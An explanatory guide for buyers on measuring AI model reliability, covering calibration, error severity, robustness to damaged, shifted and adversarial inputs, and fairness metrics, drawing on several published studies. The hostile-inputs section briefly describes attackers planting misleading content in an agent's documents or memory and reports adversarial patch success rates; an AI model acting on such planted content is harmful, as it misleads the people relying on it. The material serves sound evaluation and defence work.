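If a model's confidence reliably indicates whether its answers are correct, the buyer can act on the confident answers and check the others. The study measures confidence in three ways.

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from the share of its answers that are right. The tester sorts answers into bands by stated confidence (the study uses ten bands, each ten percentage points wide) and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

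Separation, which researchers call discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This is the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis study, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and separation, and a model gets the best expected score by giving its true chance of being right.

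The three agents below each answered the same ten questions and got the same seven right.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| D | 95% on six (all right), 35% on four (one right) | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| E | 99% on the same six, 85% on the other four | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated and Agent E is badly overconfident, but only E's confidence would help a buyer find the three mistakes. Checking E's four least confident answers would catch all of them. The two agents have almost the same Brier score, so a buyer who plans to sort cases by confidence should also ask for the separation figure.

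Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models and that Anthropic's Claude models were generally the best calibrated. But on τ-bench every model was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, though modestly. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

Separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate model on GAIA, which got 79.2% right, had a separation of 0.57.

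A model's Brier score, where lower is better, can be compared with the score it would get by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. That baseline is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page for τ-bench reports an accuracy of 60.3%, which gives a baseline of 0.24. The model's Brier score was about 0.31. (The study reports 1 minus the Brier score, or 0.695, so that higher is better.) A buyer would have been better off ignoring GPT-5.2's confidence and assuming 60% every time. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 beat its baseline, scoring 0.20 against 0.23.

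Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident, because a right answer given with 95% confidence may be marked wrong. In one set of 50 airline tasks, calibration was much better on the 26 tasks with correct answer keys than on the full set. Before rejecting a model for overconfidence, a buyer should recheck the answers that the model was most confident about but that were marked wrong.

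### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Suppose an agent handles refund requests, a wrong decision costs the company $100 on average, and a person can check a decision for $5. As with the cut-off for the fraud model, the costs determine the rule. A check is worthwhile if the chance of an error times $100 is more than $5, so the company should check any group of decisions in which fewer than 95% are right. It tests the agent on 1,000 past requests and gets these invented results:

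| Stated confidence | Requests | Right decisions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| 70% to 89% | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| Below 70% | 200 | 110 | 55% |

If the agent decides everything alone, its 145 errors cost $14,500. If people check every decision, the cost is $5,000. If they check only those below 90% confidence, it is $2,500 for the checks and $1,000 for the ten remaining errors, or $3,500 in all. Confidence is worth $1,500 per 1,000 requests here. If it carried no information, 85.5% of the decisions would be right in every band, and the company would do best to check them all. (The calculation assumes that the checkers catch every error, which real ones do not.)

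The company needs the last column of the table more than the first, because it can set its rule by the measured success rate in each band even if the agent's percentages are too high throughout. But it needs separation, and many current agents have too little of it. On GAIA, most models in the Princeton study became modestly more accurate when the team set aside their least confident answers. On τ-bench, which is closer to the refund example, this helped most models no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did slightly better.

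These results depend on asking the agent how sure it is. A review of the study's preprint on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on papers before publication, objects that such ratings are often poorly calibrated and can change with the wording of the request. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people who use leading models through the standard interfaces have no other practical method. Better methods exist, but they require access to the model's internal probabilities, another model as a judge, or a set of marked cases on which to train a separate predictor. A buyer with plenty of past cases might well find the predictor worth training.

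As another warning sign, the buyer can run the agent two or three times on the same case and send the case to a person if the results disagree. This multiplies the cost of running the agent and misses any mistake the agent makes every time. It also works only if the agent prepares a decision for approval, because running it again doesn't help once the first run has cancelled a flight.

The study does not reward an agent for asking for help. Pan and colleagues argue that testers should count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. That seems right for a customer service desk, as long as testers also record how often it happens, since an agent that handed every case to a person would never make a mistake.

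Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, and it had no way to refer his question to someone who knew the policy. It told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which was against the airline's policy. He bought a full-fare ticket, and the airline refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay damages.

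### Severity

Two agents with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of damage. One might put files in the wrong folder while the other deletes them. GPT-4o checked each agent's record against a list of rules to capture this difference. On τ-bench, for instance, the agent had to verify the customer's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, and get the customer's agreement before cancelling anything.

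GPT-4o also rated each error from 0 to 10, and the team converted the ratings into weights. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 count as low severity, with a weight of 0.25. Those up to 8 count as medium, with a weight of 0.5, and anything higher counts as high, with a weight of 1. When an agent broke several rules on one task, only the worst counts. The safety score is then:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations)

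Princeton's *Methodology* page also gives the two factors separately, as a compliance score and a severity score, and a buyer will usually want both. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of its attempts, with an average weight of 0.63, for a safety score of 0.97. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that model, the oldest in the study, broke a rule in 64% of attempts, with an average weight of 0.70, and scored 0.55. GPT-5.2's violations were far rarer but nearly as serious. Across the study, recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

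Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. If an agent deletes a database on one task in 100 and breaks no other rule, its safety score is 0.99. Averaging that with the scores for the other three parts would give a total only 0.0025 lower than if the agent had never deleted anything. The team recommends treating safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet.

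The safety score has the same problem because it is also an average. An agent that commits four low-severity violations in 100 tasks also scores 0.99, although few buyers would consider four small billing errors equivalent to one lost database. Converting ratings into weights also hides some detail. GPT-4o's instructions describe ratings of 6 to 8 as "high" and give the exposure of personal data as an example, but the team's conversion counts these as medium. A buyer should therefore read the individual violations. There are usually few enough to do so, and GPT-5.2's 5% is only about four attempts.

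Another difficulty is that a model used to judge another makes mistakes of its own. The PREreview reviewer points out that nobody has established how reliable GPT-4o is at judging harm, and the authors acknowledge the problem and plan to compare its judgements with people's. Meanwhile, a buyer can rely less on the judge by using an ordinary program to check whether a refund matched the ticket price, and by having people review all the violations the judge reports and a sample of the attempts it passed.

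### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, confidence (1 minus the Brier score) and robustness, with equal weights. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the least accurate model, Claude 3 Haiku, was right 16.7% of the time and had a reliability of 0.69. The most accurate was right 80.0% of the time and had a reliability of 0.85, a gain of 63 points in accuracy but only 16 in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than the models they replaced.

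Reliability rose by fewer points than accuracy partly because it started at 0.69 and cannot exceed 1, which left it less room to improve. From the weakest model to the strongest, the share of wrong answers fell by about three quarters, while the gap between the reliability score and 1 shrank by about half. By this measure, reliability has still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than it appears in raw points.

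More worryingly, most of the gain in reliability between the same two models came from the confidence part of the score, which rose from 0.43 to 0.81. Consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97. A model can improve on the confidence part without becoming any better at estimating when it is right. If it gave 90% confidence on every answer, it would score 0.32 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.83 at 80% accuracy. Its calibration would also improve, because its accuracy would be closer to 90%. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise reliability, but the confidence measure does not fully achieve this. Some of the improvement in calibration is probably real, since a few recent models are well calibrated at moderate accuracy. Even so, the gains that accuracy does not explain are smaller than the overall score suggests,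 which supports the paper's conclusion.

They also explain how they could be wrong. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The authors doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. For agents that act alone when the stakes are high, the authors put that point at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they do not think language-model agents are on course to reach it. None of the models in the study comes close, but the newest dates from May 2026, so the study cannot show how consistent Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is.

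### Objections to the scores

An agent that is wrong every time scores well on outcome consistency. Claude 3 Haiku got only 12.9% of GAIA right, yet its outcome consistency there was 0.84, the same as that of the most accurate model. The scoring works this way by design, to measure reliability separately from accuracy, and a predictable failure is easier to plan around than a random one. But a buyer should never rank models by consistency alone. Pan and colleagues suggest reporting how often all the repeated attempts at a task succeed. This is probably the best single figure for a purchase, because both a consistently wrong agent and an erratic one do badly on it. Agents A and B from the earlier example would score 60% and 21.6% on three attempts.

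The equal weights are a choice, and the ranking depends on them. One model got only 25.7% of GAIA right but has a reliability of 0.82, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 0.79. If the confidence part counted for 60% and the other two for 20% each, GPT-5.5 would lead by 0.79 to 0.78. The PREreview reviewer asks for guidance on choosing weights and for a check on whether the parts overlap, since overlap would make the total count some qualities twice. Rabanser and colleagues reply that equal weights are only a default and that users should look at the measures that matter for their own work. They also chose the measures before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that made progress look slow.

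Taking different routes to a correct result may be harmless. The authors agree that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and that an agent with several ways of solving a problem may cope better when one is blocked. They suggest leaving routes out of the score where differences between them do not matter. This would barely change GPT-5.5's overall score on GAIA, because its scores for outcomes, routes and costs are all close to 0.6.

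The tests also cover a narrow range of work, and neither benchmark involves medicine, law or lending. The team ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, which feeds the model its instructions and tools, and different software could produce quite different scores. The temperature setting probably makes agents look more consistent than they would be in products that run at a higher temperature to get better results. Buyers can learn from the study what to measure, but they will have to run the agent repeatedly on their own tasks, with the settings and software they will use.

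How good the results need to be depends on who acts on them. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant for a programmer who reviews every suggestion, but the authors consider it unacceptable if it works unattended. They recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into live use.

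## Measuring robustness

A seller who calls a model robust also has to name the changes it withstands, because a model can read blurred photographs well and still fail on sharp ones from another country. Pan and colleagues similarly say that any reliability claim should state the users, inputs, tools and hostile behaviour it covers. Buyers face three kinds of change, and each needs its own test.

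| Kind of change | Example for an insurer | What the buyer can test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday damage | A blurred photograph, a typing error, a reworded request | The same cases before and after the damage |
| Distribution shift | A new branch, a new year, a new kind of customer | Separate sets of real cases from its own records |
| Adversarial input | A claimant alters a picture so that the model will approve it | Attempts by hired specialists, and the harm a successful attempt could do |

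Everyday damage is the cheapest to test, because the buyer can damage cases whose right answers it already knows.

### Damaged images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for such tests. It introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs damaged by software in 15 ways, including blur, camera noise, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity each.

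To score a model on one kind of damage, a tester finds its error rate at each of the five levels. Fog hides more of a picture than a change in brightness does, so the tester then divides by the errors of a fixed yardstick, an older image model called AlexNet:

corruption error = sum of the model's five error rates / sum of AlexNet's five error rates

Here are invented results for fog:

| | Undamaged | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1 to 5 |
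|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 175% |
| AlexNet | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350% |

The model's corruption error for fog is 175 / 350, or 50%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 kinds of damage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

A model can get a low score simply because it makes few errors on undamaged images. Relative corruption error corrects for this by subtracting each model's error rate on undamaged images from its error rate at each severity level before adding the levels together. That leaves 125 for the model and 150 for AlexNet, a ratio of 83%. The model makes half as many errors in fog as AlexNet, but fog increases its errors by nearly as much.

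The 2019 results showed the same pattern. ResNet-50, one of the stronger models in the study, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on undamaged photographs, but its mean corruption error was 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness had hardly changed between the two generations of model. The newer models did better on damaged photographs mostly because they did better on all photographs.

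The same paper measures how easily small changes alter a model's answer. It uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes slightly from one frame to the next, for example by tilting or growing brighter. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes. Suppose a model changes its answer 6 times over two sequences of 31 frames, which contain 60 steps. Its flip probability is 10%. If AlexNet changes its answer 15 times, or 25%, the model's flip rate is 10 / 25, or 40%. The mean flip rate averages this over all the kinds of change. (In the noise sequences the frames do not follow from one another, so the tester compares each one with the original photograph.)

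Counting flips doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a buyer can run this test on thousands of unlabelled records. The flip rate isn't enough by itself, however, because a model that gave every picture the same answer would never flip.

The 2019 scores are now out of date. *DINOv3* (August 2025), Meta's paper on its image model of the same name, reported an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, against 24.1 for the previous version (lower is better). If these figures use the AlexNet scale, as scores on this benchmark usually do, DINOv3 makes about a fifth as many errors on damaged photographs as AlexNet did. Strong models can still differ considerably in robustness. SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on undamaged photographs (89.1% against 88.4%), but its ImageNet-C score was worse, at 30.0.

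A buyer can use the method without the benchmark. Any model can serve as the baseline, including the one the buyer uses now. The buyer can also choose the kinds of damage that its own customers and equipment cause. An insurer, for example, receives many blurred photographs of documents and few taken in snow. The mean corruption error gives all 15 kinds of damage equal weight, and ResNet-50's scores ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. Each kind needs a separate test, because training on one type of blur did not help with others in earlier research cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich. They also asked developers not to train on the ImageNet-C damage, but a buyer cannot check whether a developer complied, so it should keep its own damaged pictures private. Robustness scores may also come to affect prices. *Golden Grain* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2020) describes a marketplace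 designed to set a model's price partly by its measured robustness.

### Changes that accuracy hides

Suppose a claims model is right about 920 of 1,000 scanned documents and about 900 phone photographs of the same documents. It may have gotten 20 more documents wrong, or 70 answers may have gone from right to wrong while 50 went from wrong to right. In the second case at least 120 answers changed, and a customer who sends the same claim as a scan and then as a photograph could get two different decisions.

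A buyer can tell these cases apart by comparing the model's answers for each document with and without damage. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a paired evaluation in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. They point out that damage can also leave an answer right but lower the model's confidence in it. If the insurer automatically approves claims above 90% confidence, a drop below that level sends the claim to a person, so staff get more work even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

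Photographing real documents under many conditions takes longer than damaging pictures by program, so Wei and colleagues looked for a way to choose which pictures to photograph, using 44 image classifiers. They damaged each picture by program and noted the average probability that the model still gave to the right answer. Among the pictures that the model had got right undamaged, the 20% with the lowest averages included 67% of those it got wrong when a camera photographed them on a screen under mild conditions, and 45% of those it got wrong when the camera photographed printed copies. A random 20% would have included about a fifth of the failures.

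Ranking the pictures by the model's confidence on the undamaged versions found 58% and 36%, so a buyer who has only ordinary confidence scores can get most of the benefit. The better method requires the probability of the right answer, which some hosted models do not return.

### New places, new years and new customers

A model's results on inputs damaged by a program are a poor guide to how it will handle distribution shift, which occurs when real cases differ from those the seller used. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, such as a new collection of photographs of the same kinds of object.

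They also showed why accuracy on a shifted test is hard to interpret. In their example, Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on the shifted one, and Model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is still slightly more accurate, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5.

Effective robustness is their answer to this problem. It is a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same original score would get there:

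effective robustness = shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy

To get the expected figure, the tester runs many ordinary models on both tests, converts each accuracy into the logarithm of its odds, and fits a line through the results. An accuracy of 80%, for example, means odds of 4 to 1. After this conversion, the results lie close to a straight line. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the calculation.

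Suppose the line shows that the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right. An ordinary model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which the shift would cut to 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. A scored 75% after the shift, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. An ordinary model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which the shift would cut to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8% accuracy. B scored 76% after the shift, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points.

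B is still slightly the better purchase if the buyer's cases will look exactly like those in the shifted test. Effective robustness matters more to a buyer who expects conditions to keep changing, since A may hold up better under the next change. That is a guess about untested changes, and Taori and colleagues found few models with much effective robustness. Most techniques designed for robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, and its gains were small. On the shifted photograph collections, the largest gain they list for an accurate model was 2.1 points, and one model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than expected.

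Sellers may define "effective robustness" differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term for shifted accuracy divided by original accuracy. By that definition, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.84, and neither score depends on how other models did. The choice of original test also affects the result. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares accuracy on one shifted test with accuracy on two different original tests. If two candidates were trained on different data, no single test is the original one for both, and a seller could pick whichever test gives the better result.

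A buyer with three candidate models can compare their robustness directly on shifted test sets built from its own records. A hospital buying a scan reader, for example, could use last year's scans from its main site as the reference set, then collect further sets from a small clinic, from its newest scanner and from the most recent three months. Where possible, each set should differ from the reference in only one respect, so that the hospital can tell what caused a drop in performance.

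The same people should label all the sets by the same rules. Otherwise, a drop in the model's score could mean only that the clinic's doctors use a looser definition of the disease. Taori and colleagues used only tests whose labels people had checked carefully, so that a perfect model would lose no accuracy from one test to the other. The hospital should also compare true and false positive rates instead of accuracy, because accuracy changes with the share of patients who have the disease.

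### Agents: broken tools, new formats and reworded requests

An agent also depends on software that can fail or change, and on instructions that people phrase in their own way. Rabanser and colleagues measured all three sources of trouble with the same formula:

robustness = accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1

The team simulated tool faults by making the agent's tools fail at random, with timeouts, server errors and refused connections. It changed the environment by altering formats but not content, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM and a field called flight_number became flightNumber. It also had GPT-4o reword each instruction the way a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, missing words and typos. One reworded question was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

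The ranges below come from Princeton's tracker and cover the 15 models, with each model's scores averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Change | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Changed environment | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Most agents coped well with faults and new formats but varied widely in how they handled rewording. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising, since a broken tool seems a bigger obstacle than a missing comma. They suggest the type of task matters. An airline request leads to few possible actions however the customer phrases it, while an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA research question may start the wrong web search and never recover. On GAIA alone, Princeton's rewording scores range from 0.66 to 1.00.

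The fault test was also fairly mild, because most faults were fixed before the agent had to handle them. The paper's code gives each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, but retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of calls end in a failure that the agent has to handle. In a task with ten calls, about 19% of attempts would include such a failure. Even so, one agent scored only 0.62 on GAIA's fault test, which means its accuracy fell from 33% to about 21%. A buyer whose systems go down for an hour at a time should test with longer outages.

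The rewording test could also understate an agent's robustness. GPT-4o was told to preserve every detail, but if it dropped one from a request, any resulting failure would count against the agent. A buyer who generates rewordings this way should have a person check them or, better, collect requests that real customers have typed.

### What a ratio leaves out

A ratio compares an agent only with itself, so an agent that stays at 50% scores higher (1) than one that falls from 90% to 81% (0.9).

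| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ratio | Errors per 100 tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 90% | 81% | 0.90 | 10, then 19 |
| Agent G | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 50, then 50 |

F is the better agent under either condition, although its errors nearly doubled. In the real scores too, a more accurate agent can have a lower robustness ratio. On GAIA, an agent that was right 34.4% of the time scored a perfect 1.00 on all three ratios. Another was right 68.5% of the time and scored 0.77 on rewording, so it was still right about 53% of the time on reworded tasks. On the airline tasks, Princeton gives Claude 3 Haiku a robustness of 0.98 at an accuracy of 20.5%.

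Ratios are also noisy for weak models. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy corresponds to about 16 successes in 78 attempts, so one success more or less after the change would move a ratio by 0.06. Capping the ratio at 1 also biases it slightly downward, because the cap discards lucky gains but keeps unlucky losses. A buyer should ask for the accuracy before and after each change. The buyer should also ask on how many tasks the result changed, because an agent that solves half the tasks before rewording and a different half afterwards would still score 1.

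### Stress tests on medical questions

Testers can also make changes that ought to alter the model's answer. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a study from Microsoft Research, did this with six models and multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with medical images. Two of the question sets carry the names of the journals NEJM and JAMA. These are GPT-5's results:

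| Change | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the images | NEJM set | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the images | JAMA set | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the images | 175 NEJM questions that need them | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Reorder the options, images present | The same 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Reorder the options, images removed | The same 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Swap in an image that makes a different option correct | 40 NEJM questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

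GPT-5 would score 0.96 on the JAMA set without images by the ratio used for agents. This score is misleadingly high, because it means the model answered these picture questions almost as accurately without the pictures as with them. Some of the descriptions may give the answer away. Clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer the 175 questions without the image, and guessing would have produced 20%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which diagnoses are common in such questions, or had memorised questions available online.

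The image swap is the most worrying result for a hospital, because the model often failed to change its answer when the evidence changed. The authors acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, and 40 questions is a small test, but the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini fell by similar amounts. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed. The reordering results are weaker evidence. After reordering, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly without images and 8 more correctly with them. The authors treat the loss as a sign of shortcuts and the gain as possibly chance, though the two are nearly equal. However, every model they tested did worse after reordering when the images were missing, which supports their interpretation.

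GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer. The scoring counts a refusal as an error, but a hospital would want a scan reader to refuse when it has received no scan. A buyer can include a few cases with a missing or mismatched image in its own test and count a refusal as correct. Newer models have replaced all six, so a buyer considering a current model would have to repeat the tests, preferably with unpublished cases.

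### Hostile inputs

An adversarial input is one deliberately altered to make the model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe ordinary damage tests as measuring average performance over common changes, and adversarial robustness as performance under the worst change of a limited size. A tester can estimate the average from a sample, but finding the worst case would mean searching an enormous number of possible changes.

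A model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. If testers fool a model on 30% of cases, its true robustness is at most 70%, and a cleverer tester might lower that figure. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that new defences often failed quickly against new attacks. A seller's statement that a model withstood a list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if the developer trained the model on the same attacks.

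A certified guarantee is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer to a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right and for which such a proof exists. No attack that stays below the stated size can reduce the model's accuracy on the test set below this share.

One common method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and takes the majority answer. The larger the majority, the further an attacker would have to move the picture to overturn it. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and 90% of the copies get the same answer. The guaranteed distance is then 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32, where 1.28 is the point below which 90% of a normal distribution lies. (The tester estimates the 90% from a finite number of copies, so there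 is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.)

To find the distance between two pictures, the tester squares the change in every pixel value, adds the squares and takes the square root. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each of them by one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale gives a distance of about 1.5, nearly five times the guarantee, though no person would notice the difference. The proof also doesn't cover a rotated picture or a forged document, and an answer that is proven to stay the same under small changes can still be wrong. A small change is hard to define for text, since a single "not" can reverse a request. A buyer offered a certificate should ask which changes it covers, how large they can be, and for what share of the cases.

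Results of attack tests may not carry over from one setting to another. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM* (2026) tests models that locate objects in images against patterns designed to confuse them. On images like those used to design the patterns, the attack succeeded against one small model, InternVL3-2B, 57.7% of the time, nearly always by making it miss the object. On Waymo images, which were not used in the design, the success rate fell to 35.4%, but in 87% of those failures the model put the object in the wrong place or mistook it for something else. Another system can detect a missing object more easily than a misplaced or misidentified one, so the failures on the Waymo images may be more dangerous even though they were less frequent. Buyers should run attack tests on their own kind of images and record how the model fails as well as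 how often.

Most buyers will need to hire specialists to attack the system, tell them how the defences work, and record how much effort each successful attack took. The Princeton study left out hostile attacks, so its scores don't measure resistance to them. Attackers can also target agents through the material they read. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted misleading content in the documents or memory that an agent relied on. Since no test can show that every attack will fail, the buyer should also check what a successful one could achieve. For example, a rule that an agent can refund at most $100 without approval limits the loss whatever the attacker writes.

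### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether a developer has to give up ordinary accuracy to make a model robust. The clearest evidence that this is necessary concerns adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately altered inputs. Taori and colleagues tested such models on video, scoring each by its worst answer among neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. The models' average effective robustness was 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another, meaning their accuracy fell less than expected. But on the same hard frames, the adversarially trained versions of one design were still less accurate than the ordinary version, by 8.5 points and 0.7 points, because they had started from a lower accuracy.

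Other evidence suggests that how much accuracy a model loses by becoming more robust depends on the kind of robustness and on the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich found three ways to make models better at handling everyday damage to images without losing accuracy. DINOv3 is better than its predecessor on both damaged and undamaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite a result that, for some simple models, robustness to attack takes far more training data than accuracy does. If that holds more widely, part of the apparent trade-off is due to a shortage of data. Resistance to everyday damage therefore seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all, while resistance to deliberate attack has usually reduced it, at least for image classifiers trained on a fixed amount of data.

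Whether a hardened model is worth its lower accuracy on normal inputs depends on how often the buyer will face attacks. Suppose an insurer's ordinary fraud model classifies 94% of normal claims and 10% of manipulated ones correctly, while a hardened version classifies 88% and 50% correctly. If all errors cost the same, the hardened version is better only when more than 13% of claims are manipulated. If an error on a manipulated claim costs 20 times as much, the hardened version is better above about 0.7%. The insurer can estimate the current share of manipulated claims from past investigations, but it should expect that share to rise once fraudsters learn that the ordinary model is easy to fool.

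## Measuring fairness

A fairness test splits the test cases by group and compares the model's results for each group. The arithmetic is as simple as it is for accuracy. The hard part is deciding which results ought to be equal, because a model that treats two groups equally by one reasonable measure will usually treat them unequally by another. (The US government's contract term "unbiased AI" is about political neutrality in language models, which is a separate matter.)

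### Three ways to compare groups

The simplest measure is equal selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision, such as an interview or a loan. American employment regulators compare these rates with the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a hiring tool recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 (the four-fifths rule) as a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also too large to be chance. The ratio can hide a large difference when nearly everyone gets the favourable decision. If an insurer clears 99% of one group's claims and 96% of another's, the ratio is 0.97, although the insurer refuses the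 second group's claims four times as often.

Equal error rates means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in every group. Equal precision means that the model's positive predictions are correct equally often in every group. Calibration within groups extends this idea to the whole range of scores, so that, for example, 30% of the people who score 30% in each group turn out to be positive. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score can be calibrated for both groups and still be less precise for one of them above a given cut-off, because the groups' scores are distributed differently.

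### Why the measures conflict

Suppose an insurer runs its fraud model only on claims that a first check has marked as doubtful. Of 1,000 such claims from younger customers, 500 are fraudulent, and of 1,000 from older customers, 200 are. The base rate, which is the share of claims in a group that are fraudulent, is 50% for younger customers and 20% for older ones. The model has the same precision and true positive rate for both groups.

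| | Younger customers | Older customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 500 | 800 |
| Frauds the model flags | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims the model flags | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of claims not flagged | 50% | 80% |

An honest younger customer is four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest older one. The impact ratio is 50 / 80, or 0.63, so the model also fails the four-fifths rule.

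The insurer cannot fix this without giving something up. To raise the older customers' false positive rate to 20%, it would have to flag another 120 honest people. If it caught no more fraud, precision for older customers would fall to 50% and nobody would benefit. It could instead raise the cut-off for younger customers until the model flagged only 5% of the honest ones, but it would then miss more of their frauds. If it flagged 200 claims from each group, it would catch at most 200 of the younger customers' 500 frauds.

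The same thing happens with any numbers. A model catches a share of the frauds equal to its true positive rate, and precision fixes how many honest claims it flags for each fraud it catches. Dividing by the number of honest claims gives the formula in Chouldechova's paper:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the younger customers and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the older ones. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

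Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They asked for calibration within groups, the same average score for truly positive people in both groups, and the same average score for truly negative people in both groups. Call those two averages *x* and *y*, and let *b* be a group's base rate. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y* = *b*. Rearranging gives:

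*y* / (1 − *x*) = *b* / (1 − *b*)

The left side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The one exception is a perfect model, for which *x* is 1 and *y* is 0 and the division is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

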